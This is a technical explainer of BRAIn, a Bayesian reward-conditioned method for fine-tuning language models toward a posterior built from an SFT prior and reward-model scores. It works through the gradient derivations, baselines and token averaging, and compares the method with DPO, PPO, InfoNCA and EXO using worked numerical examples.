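# BRAIn: Bayesian reward-conditioned amortized inference for aligning language models

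## The problem BRAIn addresses and the distribution it trains toward

BRAIn, short for Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference, is a method for training a language model toward responses that people prefer. Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues at IBM Research introduced it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. The method relies on a reward model, a second network that scores responses. BRAIn uses Bayes' rule to define a target distribution over responses, then trains a new model to match it.

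### Reward models and RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every response y to a prompt x. Developers pre-train it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, which yields the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, p(y|x). People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained on their choices to give each response a score, r(x,y). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced by a linear layer that produces a single number.

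The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects the choices to the scores. It supposes that each response has a positive strength g and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability g₁/(g₁+g₂). With g = exp(r), this becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1+exp(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the human choices in the data are as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt has no effect.

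Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the language model. The model in training is the policy, q_θ(y|x). It begins as a copy of the SFT model, and training adjusts its parameters θ to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − γ KL(q_θ‖p),

where the average E runs over the policy's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(a‖b) is the average of log(a/b) over samples from a. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they drift apart, and γ sets the price of drifting. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for the penalty, among them that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. There is a further reason, which would hold even for a perfect reward model. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better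 viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, a policy that maximizes reward alone ends up giving all its probability to the single best-scoring response.

With the penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

t(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/γ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the SFT model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Ziegler and colleagues already used this formula as a yardstick in 2019. They drew many continuations from the original model, reweighted them by exp(r/γ) and so estimated the reward of the ideal policy. Their own policy still fell well short of it after training on two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

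The standard way to pursue the optimum is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely while limiting how much the policy changes. PPO also needs a value model, another network that predicts the expected reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) initializes this network as a copy of the reward model and fixes the penalty coefficient at 0.05. PPO is resource-intensive because the policy must keep generating text during training and several large networks must be in memory at once.

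Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids most of that machinery. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearranged the formula for t(y|x) to express the reward as a log-ratio between the optimal policy and the SFT model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving a classification loss on pairs of responses that requires no separate reward model and no text generation during training. DPO soon became the more popular choice, but Pandey and colleagues object that it discards information. A preference pair records only which response won, while a reward model can also estimate by how much.

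### Older methods that match a distribution

BRAIn builds on a less popular line of work that treats alignment as making one distribution resemble another. Such methods must choose a direction for the divergence. The forward KL, KL(t‖q_θ), averages over samples from the target, so it penalizes a policy that gives low probability to responses that are likely under the target. The reverse KL, KL(q_θ‖t), averages over samples from the policy, so it penalizes responses that are unlikely under the target. A policy that covers only part of the target can have a fairly low reverse KL but a very high forward KL. Both directions would have the same minimum if the policy could represent the target exactly, but a real network usually cannot, so the choice of direction determines which errors remain.

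RLHF already belongs in this picture. Substituting the formula for t into its objective gives

E[r(x,y)] − γ KL(q_θ‖p) = γ log Z(x) − γ KL(q_θ‖t),

and since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, maximizing the left side means minimizing the reverse KL to t. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved this equivalence and set it beside a family of methods that minimize the forward KL.

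The first of that family was Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), from Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*. DPG accepts any target whose probabilities one can compute up to a constant, including t(y|x). Because it cannot sample from the target, it samples from a proposal q'(y|x), a model that generates text easily, and corrects for the difference by weighting each sample:

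gradient = E over q' of [ t(y|x)/q'(y|x) · ∇ log q_θ(y|x) ].

A sample gets more weight when its probability is higher under the target than under the proposal. Using the current policy as the proposal made training hard to stabilize, so Parshakova and colleagues kept the proposal fixed and replaced it only when the policy had become better. In their tests on 30-digit binary strings, DPG's cross-entropy (a measure of fit to test data) was within about 2% of what they reached by training on true samples from the target.

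*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applied DPG to GPT-2 in a framework called Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). The user states constraints, for example that every text should concern sports and half should mention a female character, and GDC's target is the distribution closest to the original model that meets them. If the only constraint is that every text must pass a yes-or-no test, the target is the original model conditioned on passing, so the texts that pass keep their relative probabilities and the rest are excluded. BRAIn's target extends this conditioning to graded judgments.

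When the SFT model is the proposal, these methods all weight each response in proportion to exp(r/γ), so at γ = 1 a response that scores five points above another counts about 148 times as much. A few samples then dominate each gradient estimate, and the estimates vary widely from batch to batch. To reduce this variance, Korbak and colleagues subtracted a baseline from the weights, a technique from reinforcement learning, and named the result GDC++. In one task, they trained a small GPT-2 to use the word "amazing", which it originally did in about one text in 10,000. With batches of 256 samples, GDC++ brought the word into half of the texts after a million samples, while GDC without the baseline never reached half.

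In its ICML abstract, *BRAIn* (2024) attributes the little success of distribution matching in RLHF mainly to high gradient variance. The GDC++ experiments make this plausible but do not settle it, because they used models of 117 million parameters and constraints on words, topics and sentiment, with no reward model trained on human preferences.

### The reward-conditioned posterior

Pandey and colleagues begin with a binary variable G, which equals 1 if a response is good. The reward model supplies p(G=1|x,y), the probability that response y to prompt x is good. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the SFT model's responses once we know that the response is good:

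p(y|x,G=1) = p(y|x) p(G=1|x,y) / p(G=1|x).

BRAIn trains toward this reward-conditioned posterior, in which the SFT model is the prior and the reward model provides the evidence. Earlier reward-conditioned methods such as Quark feed the reward to the model as an extra input during training and set it high at inference. BRAIn's policy doesn't need this input because the distribution it learns to imitate is already conditioned on G=1.

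Under the Bradley-Terry model, the posterior takes a familiar shape in four steps.

1. The denominator p(G=1|x) is the average goodness of the SFT model's responses, the sum of p(ȳ|x) p(G=1|x,ȳ) over all responses ȳ.
2. Dividing numerator and denominator by p(G=1|x,y) leaves p(y|x) on top. The sum below now contains only ratios, p(G=1|x,ȳ)/p(G=1|x,y).
3. Pandey and colleagues let the probability of being good play the part of the Bradley-Terry strength g. The ratio of two strengths depends only on the difference in reward, so each ratio equals exp((r(x,ȳ) − r(x,y))/γ).
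4. The factor exp(−r(x,y)/γ) is common to the whole sum. Moving it to the top gives

p(y|x,G=1) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/γ) / Z(x).

The resulting posterior is t(y|x), the optimal policy of RLHF with PPO. The derivation depends on its third step, which is an assumption about what "good" means. Comparisons between responses can show that one is twice as strong as another, but not how likely either is to be good. The derivation still works because the posterior depends only on the ratios.

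The temperature γ is less well justified. A reward model trained on the standard Bradley-Terry loss implies γ = 1, and the first version of the paper stated the equality only for that value. Any other value raises every ratio of goodness to the power 1/γ. Developers can legitimately use this to make the target favor outputs with higher goodness more or less strongly, but the choice is theirs and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

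A small example shows the update at work. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and γ = 1.

| Response | Prior | Reward | Prior × exp(reward) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Response C goes from least to most likely, and A keeps a sizeable share of the probability because the SFT model gave it the highest probability. At γ = 0.5 the posterior is sharper, about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. At γ = 2 it is nearly flat, about 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. A policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of only 0.64 to the posterior at γ = 1, but an infinite forward KL, because it gives no probability to A and B.

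The posterior depends on the kind of reward model. In the first version of their paper, Pandey and colleagues consider a classifier that judges single responses, such as a detector of positive sentiment, and set p(G=1|x,y) = σ(r(x,y)). With the same priors and scores, the posterior is then about 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27, and A still has the highest probability. The sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so further increases in a high score have less and less effect. Adding a constant to all three scores would change this posterior but not the Bradley-Terry one.

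### What the Bayesian reading adds

With a Bradley-Terry reward model, BRAIn trains toward the already known optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty. Calling the SFT model a prior and this policy a posterior changes only the terminology, and this Bayesian interpretation was also known. In 2022, Korbak, Perez and Buckley defined a binary "optimality" variable with probability exp(r), for rewards of zero or less, and derived the same posterior. They concluded that RLHF with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, a standard technique that fits a manageable distribution to a posterior by minimizing the reverse KL.

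BRAIn's derivation gives a reason for the exponential in the target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley include it by definition and mention that other choices exist. Pandey and colleagues derive it from the assumption behind the reward model's training, so a developer who changes the reward model also learns how to change the target. The abstract says this generalizes the targets of DPG, GDC and DPO. That overstates the difference from DPG, which Parshakova and colleagues designed for any target computable up to a constant, including p(y|x) p(G=1|x,y), so BRAIn's advance is a principled way of choosing the target.

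The Bayesian view is also useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. This distinguishes a target that misrepresents what people want from a policy that fails to match the target, two failures that RLHF tends to blur together. But Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the view gives limited guidance on settings such as the strength of the KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the formal result applies to an explicit KL penalty in the limit of full convergence, and probably fails when developers instead stop training early to keep the policy close to its starting point.

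### Why BRAIn trains a model to imitate the posterior

Knowing the posterior's formula is not enough to generate text from it. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the posterior assigns probabilities to whole responses, and Z(x) is a sum over more responses than any computer could list. One workaround is exact rejection sampling, which draws responses from the SFT model and keeps each with probability exp((r − r_max)/γ), where r_max is the highest reward available. At γ = 1, this takes 2.6 draws on average for the three responses above. If nearly all responses scored ten points below the best, it would take thousands of draws, up to about 22,000, for each response kept. The method also requires r_max or an upper bound on it, which nobody knows for a neural reward model.

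Rejection sampling repeats this work for every new prompt. Amortized inference trains a model once to produce posterior-like responses directly, so each response then takes no more computation than ordinary generation. The conference slides for IBM Research's *BRAIn* describe the ideal procedure as drawing responses from the posterior and maximizing the average log-probability that the policy gives them, which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL. Because posterior samples are unavailable, BRAIn samples from a proposal distribution, initially the SFT model, and weights the samples as DPG does, with a new baseline to reduce variance.

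## How the training gradient is computed

### From the forward KL to weighted samples

BRAIn minimizes the forward KL as DPG does, with weighted samples from a proposal q'(y|x), a technique called importance sampling. Pandey and colleagues give each sampled response the weight

α = p(y|x) p(G=1|x,y) / q'(y|x).

Strictly, the denominator should also contain p(G=1|x), which is too large a sum to compute. BRAIn therefore draws a group of n responses to the same prompt and divides each weight by the group's total:

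α̂ᵢ = αᵢ / (α₁ + … + αₙ).

The unknown factor is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, these target weights are the softmax of r(x,yᵢ)/γ + log p(yᵢ|x) − log q'(yᵢ|x), where a softmax exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. While the proposal is still the SFT model, the two log terms cancel, leaving only the reward term. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so a group with one sample of each has target weights of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at γ = 1.

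The resulting gradient is Σ α̂ᵢ ∇log q_θ(yᵢ|x). Every weight is positive, so each update pushes the probability of every response in the group upward, including A, the worst of the three. With unlimited samples this would do no harm, because probabilities must add up to one, so responses with small weights would lose probability to those with large ones. With a few dozen samples from an enormous space, the update mostly favors the responses the proposal produced over all those it didn't. Pandey and colleagues found that training this way converged very slowly.

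Dividing by the group's total also introduces a bias. A target weight cannot exceed 1, so no response can count for more than n times the average, however large its true weight. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) gives this bias as proportional to 1/n. In the example, groups of two drawn from the SFT model would train the policy toward probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, whereas the posterior probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Groups of 32 would come much closer, at about 0.19, 0.30 and 0.51.

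### A baseline from the same samples

The vector ∇log q_θ(y|x), known as the score, points in the direction that makes response y more likely. Its average over the policy's own responses is always zero:

Σ q_θ(y|x) ∇log q_θ(y|x) = Σ ∇q_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all responses. Subtracting this average from the gradient would change nothing. BRAIn instead subtracts an estimate of it from the same n samples, and that estimate is usually not zero. Because the samples come from the proposal, the estimate needs importance weights of its own:

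βᵢ = q_θ(yᵢ|x) / q'(yᵢ|x), β̂ᵢ = βᵢ / (β₁ + … + βₙ).

If a group happens to contain too many responses of one kind, the same accident distorts both the gradient and the baseline, and much of the error cancels in the difference. This gives BRAIn's gradient estimate:

Σ (α̂ᵢ − β̂ᵢ) ∇log q_θ(yᵢ|x).

The target weight α̂ is a response's share of the posterior within the group, and the policy weight β̂ is its share of the current policy, both corrected for how often the proposal generates it. Training pushes a response's probability up if β̂ is smaller than α̂ and down if it is larger. The table tracks the group of A, B and C as the policy changes, with the SFT model as the proposal throughout.

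| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Policy weights β̂ | Net weights α̂ − β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 (SFT model) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.24, −0.09, +0.33 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.17, 0.28, 0.56 | −0.08, −0.03, +0.11 |
| 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 (posterior) | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.94 | +0.07, +0.21, −0.28 |

At the start, the update raises only C's probability. The weights shrink as the policy approaches the posterior and reach zero when the two match. In the last row, the policy has moved past the posterior, so the update lowers the probability of the highest-scoring response, which a method that only maximized reward would never do. The weights also depend on the other responses in the group. B's net weight starts negative here because C is present, but in a group of A, A and B it would start at +0.24.

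GDC++, the earlier method with a baseline, relies on the same fact about the score. Korbak and colleagues weight each sample by P/q' − Z q_θ/q', where P is the target before normalization and Z is its sum over all texts. Their gradient estimate remains unbiased for the ordinary forward KL, and with the exact Z its weights also vanish when the policy matches the target. But Z has to be estimated. This was manageable in their experiments because there were no prompts, so a single Z served the whole run and samples from every stage of training could improve the estimate. With prompts, each prompt x has its own Z(x) and perhaps a few dozen samples to estimate it from. Self-normalization removes Z(x). It also keeps every net weight between −1 and 1 and makes each group's weights sum to exactly zero, whereas the GDC++ weights have no upper limit and sum to zero only on average.

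### The divergence behind the gradient

Both parts of BRAIn's estimate are biased for the ordinary forward KL. A biased gradient can lead training to the wrong place, so Pandey and colleagues asked which objective their estimate does follow. They call it the self-normalized KL divergence:

Dₙ = E[ Σ α̂ᵢ log(α̂ᵢ/β̂ᵢ) ],

where the average runs over groups of n responses from the proposal. Each group yields two small probability distributions, the target weights and the policy weights, and Dₙ is the average KL divergence between them.

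The paper's first theorem is that BRAIn's estimate is unbiased for the gradient of −Dₙ. The target weights do not depend on θ, so the gradient comes only from log β̂ᵢ, which equals log βᵢ minus the logarithm of the group's total. The gradient of the first term is the score of yᵢ, and the gradient of the second is the group's average score, weighted by β̂. Multiplying the difference by α̂ᵢ and summing over the group gives the formula above. The baseline therefore reduces the variance and is also part of the exact gradient of a well-defined loss.

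The second theorem is that Dₙ is zero only when the policy equals the posterior. If they are equal, the two sets of weights agree in every group. If they differ, some response y₊ must be more likely under the posterior than under the policy, and another, y₋, must be less likely. In a group of one y₊ and n − 1 copies of y₋, the target weight of y₊ is larger than its policy weight, so that group's divergence is positive. The proposal can generate such a group, so the average is positive too.

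This argument holds only when n is at least 2. A single response always has α̂ = β̂ = 1, so D₁ is zero for every policy and gives no training signal. For any larger group, the minimum is at the posterior. In the example, groups of two would now lead to the posterior probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, because the baseline corrects the error that self-normalization alone would leave.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can generate every response the posterior allows, and that the proposal can generate every response the policy can. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every token some probability, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. But a finite training run never includes samples of most responses. Ward, Beaumont and Fasiolo (2024), in *SoftCVI*, explain why this is a problem for a loss of the same form, used to approximate posteriors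 in Bayesian statistics. The loss depends only on ratios within a group, so the policy can match the posterior on the sampled region up to a constant factor and still be wrong overall. For instance, it could halve the probability of every sampled response and give the rest to text that the proposal never produces, and the loss would not change. Drawing new samples from the updated policy makes this error less likely to last, because such text then begins to appear in the groups.

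Ward and colleagues derive their loss by treating the problem as classification. The task is to identify which member of a group came from the posterior when the others came from a second distribution. If the second distribution is the proposal, α̂ gives the correct probability that each member is the one from the posterior, and β̂ is the policy's estimate of that probability. Training minimizes the usual classification loss. They note that at the optimum the gradient is zero for every possible group, so its variance is also zero.

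The guarantee is weaker when the policy cannot represent the posterior, as is normal for a neural network. The best policy training can reach then depends on the proposal and on n, and it approaches the best policy under the ordinary forward KL only as n grows. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect for tasks with a checkable answer. It gives each of N sampled answers the weight r/K − 1/N, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K is the number of correct answers. Its estimate is also unbiased for an objective that changes with the sample size, and that objective approaches the log-probability of a correct answer as N grows. BRAIn's net weights have exactly the same form at the start of training if goodness is pass or fail. In both methods, a larger group changes what training optimizes as well as reducing the noise.

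### The training loop

BRAIn alternates between generating responses and learning from them. With the settings in the paper, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The policy and the proposal both start as copies of the SFT model.
2. The proposal generates 32 responses to each of a random set of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
3. The program stores each response with its reward, its log-probabilities under the proposal and the SFT model, and its target weight at γ = 1. It adds these groups to those from earlier rounds.
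4. The policy takes 250 gradient steps. Each step uses four prompts with all their responses, computes β̂ from the current policy and applies the net weights.
5. The policy's parameters are copied into the proposal, and the loop returns to step 2, for 40 rounds in all.

This adds up to 10,000 gradient steps on 128 responses each. Only the policy weights change between steps, so, unlike in PPO, the 250 steps need no text generation, and the reward model and the SFT model can stay out of memory while the policy trains. Groups from earlier rounds remain usable because each response is stored with its probability under the proposal that produced it. The version of Dₙ being minimized therefore differs slightly between rounds, but every version reaches its minimum at the posterior. Unlike DPG and GDC++, BRAIn replaces its proposal on a fixed schedule, whether or not the policy has improved.

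Pandey and colleagues trained the network with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For the dialogue model, they used QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ in both cases.

### Averaging over tokens

In the theory, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Pandey and colleagues use the average over the tokens in their experiments instead, which changes the optimum.

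At the minimum of Dₙ, the target and policy weights agree in every group. With sums, this means that for any two responses

log[q_θ(y₁|x)/p(y₁|x)] − log[q_θ(y₂|x)/p(y₂|x)] = (r₁ − r₂)/γ.

If two responses each have L tokens, averaging divides both terms on the left by L, so the gap between the full log-ratios must be L(r₁ − r₂)/γ. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature from γ to γ/L. For 30-token responses at γ = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by e³⁰, about ten trillion, instead of by 2.7. If A, B and C were each ten tokens long, the target would give C about 99.99% of the probability. When lengths differ, no single temperature describes the result, and the same average log-ratio moves a long response further from the SFT model than a short one.

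This is an inference from the formulas, and 10,000 steps at a low learning rate may well stop far short of such an extreme optimum. Still, it means that γ = 1 in the experiments does not correspond to the posterior at γ = 1, and that the pull toward the SFT model is much weaker than one would expect from that setting.

Experience with DPO supports the calculation. A length-normalized variant of DPO averages the log-ratios in the same way, and its users compensate with a much larger KL coefficient, the number that multiplies the log-ratios in DPO's loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use 0.005 for whole-response log-ratios but 2.0 with length normalization, because they say normalizing weakens the KL constraint. This is a 400-fold increase, for training responses that average between 235 and 366 tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024),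 a report on training open language models, settles on 5 for length-normalized DPO. BRAIn's experiments did not adjust γ in this way.

There are still good reasons to average. *Limite 1B* (2026), which also uses a coefficient of 5, notes that summed log-ratios grow with the number of tokens, so a gap between two responses partly reflects their lengths. In BRAIn, once the policy has moved away from the proposal, the summed log-ratios of long responses can also easily differ by ten or more. The softmax would then give nearly all the policy weight to one of the 32 responses, whereas averaging keeps the weight spread across the group.

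### Tests of the baseline

To measure variance, Pandey and colleagues replaced the language models with two Gaussian distributions, a target and a policy. They estimated the gradient from eight samples, repeated this 2,000 times and found that the self-normalized baseline reduced the variance. To see why, suppose the policy and the proposal already equal a target with variance 1. The correct gradient for the mean is then zero. Without a baseline, the estimate is the average of eight random deviations, which has a variance of 1/8, while with the baseline every estimate is exactly zero.

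The ablation on real tasks is stronger evidence. Pandey and colleagues retrained their models with a baseline that was not self-normalized, and again with no baseline. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the training reward model scored the policy's response above the reference response, for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and dialogue (Anthropic HH).

| Gradient estimate | TL;DR | Anthropic HH |
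|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized baseline (BRAIn) | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Baseline without self-normalization | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| No baseline | 61.1 | 58.3 |

The ordinary baseline adds less than one point, and self-normalization adds more than 30. The training reward model is a poor measure of whether people would like the responses, but a fair measure of how effective the gradient is. The runs had a limited number of steps, so the table cannot show whether the weaker versions would have matched the stronger ones with more training.

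Lower variance may not be the whole explanation, because token averaging affects the versions differently. Without a baseline, when responses have equal length, averaging only rescales the gradient, and the run moves toward roughly the ordinary posterior at γ = 1 as long as the samples come from the SFT model. The self-normalized baseline instead moves the run toward the sharper target derived above, which favors high rewards far more strongly. If Pandey and colleagues averaged over tokens in every run, removing the baseline changed the target as well as the noise. Repeating the comparison with summed log-probabilities, or with γ raised to about the length of a response, would separate the two effects.

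## How the objective relates to DPO and to PPO-based RLHF

BRAIn, DPO and RLHF with PPO all have the same ideal solution, the SFT model reweighted by exp(r/γ). They differ in the data they learn from and in how they measure the distance to that solution. BRAIn is closer to DPO than to PPO-based RLHF, and Pandey and colleagues prove that BRAIn's loss reduces to DPO's under three restrictions.

### DPO as a special case

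The proposal must remain the SFT model, each group must contain only two responses, y_w and y_l, and y_w, the one with the higher reward, must receive all the target weight. The last restriction replaces the softmax with an argmax, which gives 1 to the largest entry and 0 to the rest.

1. With target weights of 1 and 0, the group's divergence Σ α̂ᵢ log(α̂ᵢ/β̂ᵢ) reduces to −log β̂_w.
2. Because the proposal is the SFT model, β̂_w = u_w/(u_w + u_l), where u = q_θ(y|x)/p(y|x).
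3. Dividing top and bottom by u_w gives 1/(1 + u_l/u_w), which is the sigmoid of log u_w − log u_l.

The loss is therefore

−log σ( log[q_θ(y_w|x)/p(y_w|x)] − log[q_θ(y_l|x)/p(y_l|x)] ).

Pandey and colleagues describe this as exactly DPO's loss, but DPO multiplies both log-ratios by a KL coefficient, which is missing here. The theorem therefore yields DPO with that coefficient set to 1. This is a high value, since Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat 0.05 as standard in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. The temperature γ cannot replace the coefficient, because dividing both rewards by γ does not change which is larger. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as in BRAIn's experiments, comes closer to replacing it. For two responses of L tokens each, averaging has the same effect as a coefficient of 1/L, or about 0.03 for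 a 30-token summary.

The theorem also concerns a specific variant, DPO-sft, because the proof needs response pairs sampled from the SFT model and labeled by a reward model. Public preference data often don't meet this requirement because they contain responses from other models.

### Soft and hard labels

Argmax discards the size of the reward gap. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.2 and another a gap of 3. At γ = 1, softmax gives the winners target weights of 0.55 and 0.95, while argmax gives both a weight of 1. Every policy weight starts at 0.5, so the softmax loss pushes the two winners up with net weights of 0.05 and 0.45. The argmax loss uses 0.5 for both, even though under the Bradley-Terry model people would choose the loser of the close pair 45% of the time.

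The soft loss reaches its minimum when the difference in log-ratios equals the reward gap, but the hard loss has no minimum because −log σ(z) keeps falling as z grows. Under the hard loss, the policy therefore keeps moving until training ends or conflicting pairs stop it.

DPO on human choices is less crude than this comparison suggests. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer y₁ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the target weight α̂₁ at γ = 1. With a KL coefficient of 1, DPO's expected loss on the pair is then

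−α̂₁ log β̂₁ − α̂₂ log β̂₂.

When human choices average out to BRAIn's soft target, DPO's expected loss on those choices is BRAIn's two-sample loss plus a term that does not depend on the policy, so the expected gradients are identical. With two samples per prompt, BRAIn's only advantage over this form of DPO is that it removes the noise in individual choices, and this requires a reward model whose gaps reflect how often people disagree. The advantage over DPO-sft is more fundamental because the reward model there always labels the same output as the winner, so more labels for the same pair never reveal how close the comparison was.

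### From DPO-sft to BRAIn in three steps

Pandey and colleagues measured the effect of each restriction by removing them one at a time in experiments on Anthropic HH. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model's response beat the reference response, as judged separately by the training reward model and by Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was not used in training.

| Training method | Training reward model | Mixtral |
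|---|---|---|
| DPO-sft, 16 pairs per prompt | 87.4 | 66.8 |
| Soft weights, 16 pairs per prompt | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| Soft weights, all 32 responses compared at once | 93.3 | 73.9 |
| The same with a refreshed proposal (BRAIn) | 95.4 | 74.4 |

Comparing all 32 responses at once gives the largest improvement on both measures. When only two responses are compared, training always raises the probability of the better one, even if both are poor.

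Refreshing the proposal adds two points with the training reward model but only half a point with Mixtral, and that half point is well within the error bars of about 1.2 points. These bars match the sampling error for about 5,000 test prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs.

The first version of the paper reports two more tests, both scored by the training reward model. As the number of responses per prompt rose from 2 to 32, BRAIn's gains leveled off at 8, while DPO-sft kept improving slowly. Without proposal refreshes, the TL;DR score fell from 95.2 to 93.5, a drop similar to the one on Anthropic HH. A developer could probably keep most of BRAIn's benefit by sampling eight responses per prompt from the SFT model once, before training.

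### The same loss in two other papers

Two groups at Tsinghua University published almost the same loss in February 2024, the month BRAIn first appeared. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call theirs InfoNCA. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, derive a reward-weighted version of DPO to compare with their own method. In this report's notation, with b for DPO's KL coefficient, both losses are

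−Σ α̂ᵢ log β̂ᵢ, where α̂ = softmax(rᵢ/γ) and β̂ = softmax(b log[q_θ(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ|x)]).

When the SFT model is the proposal, BRAIn's loss is this formula with b = 1, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy. BRAIn does not have the coefficient b, but it adds corrections that allow samples from a different proposal. The coefficient changes the optimum to p(y|x) exp(r/(γb)), up to normalization, so the formula with γ = 1 and b = 0.1 has the same optimum as BRAIn with γ = 0.1.

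Chen and colleagues also show that DPO is a special case of their loss. They take two responses and let γ approach zero, which turns the softmax into an argmax. Their result is more general than BRAIn's theorem because their loss contains b, which lets them recover DPO with any KL coefficient.

Their experiments partly support using whole groups. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt and a GPT-4 rating for each. InfoNCA scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten, compared with 7.34 for DPO. DPO on all six possible pairs reached only 7.38, so the extra comparisons alone explain little of the gain. But in human comparisons with standard DPO, InfoNCA won 56.9% of the time, slightly less than the 58.1% for a DPO variant that paired the best response with each of the other three. The InfoNCA formula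 also assumes that responses are sampled from the SFT model, while the UltraFeedback responses came from other language models. BRAIn's importance weights correct for such a mismatch if the proposal's probabilities are known.

### The dispute over forward and reverse KL

PPO minimizes the reverse KL to the posterior, while BRAIn approaches the forward KL as its groups grow. Ji and colleagues argue that the forward direction is the wrong one. Their own method, Efficient Exact Optimization (EXO), uses the same two sets of weights in the opposite order:

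Σ β̂ᵢ log(β̂ᵢ/α̂ᵢ).

Ji and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples, EXO's gradient has the same direction as that of the RLHF objective, while the gradient of reward-weighted DPO matches that of the forward KL. The difference matters because the policy usually cannot match the target exactly. If the target has two separate peaks and the policy can form only one, minimizing the forward KL spreads the policy across both peaks and the unlikely region between them, while minimizing the reverse KL lets it settle on a single peak. Ji and colleagues consider the latter better for generating good responses.

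The first experiment used movie reviews. GPT-2 Large had to write positive continuations, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. EXO earned more reward than DPO and PPO at the same distance from the SFT model. Reward-weighted DPO did worse with eight responses per prompt than with four. Later experiments trained Pythia-2.8B models on summarization and dialogue. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one people had chosen in the dataset.

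| Method | Divergence | TL;DR | Anthropic HH (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted DPO | Forward KL | 41 | 49 |
| PPO | Reverse KL | 52 | 52 |
| EXO | Reverse KL | 64 | 60 |

This is serious evidence against BRAIn's choice, because reward-weighted DPO is close to BRAIn without proposal refreshes. But the direction of the divergence cannot be the whole explanation, since EXO and PPO share a direction and still differ by 12 and 8 points. In dialogue, reward-weighted DPO also beat PPO on the three other measures that Ji and colleagues report. For example, GPT-4 preferred reward-weighted DPO's responses to the SFT model's 75.5% of the time, against 66.5% for PPO's. The decline from four to eight responses also does not appear in BRAIn's experiments, where win rates improved up to eight. The two results are hard to compare, because the movie-review test plots reward against distance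 from the SFT model, while BRAIn's test measures only win rates.

When the policy rarely produces a good response, the forward KL raises that response's probability faster than the reverse KL does. Suppose that responses A, B and C have target weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, but policy weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. BRAIn, which uses the forward KL, gives C a net weight of +0.66. EXO, which uses the reverse KL, multiplies each response's contribution to the gradient by its policy weight, so C gets only about +0.05.

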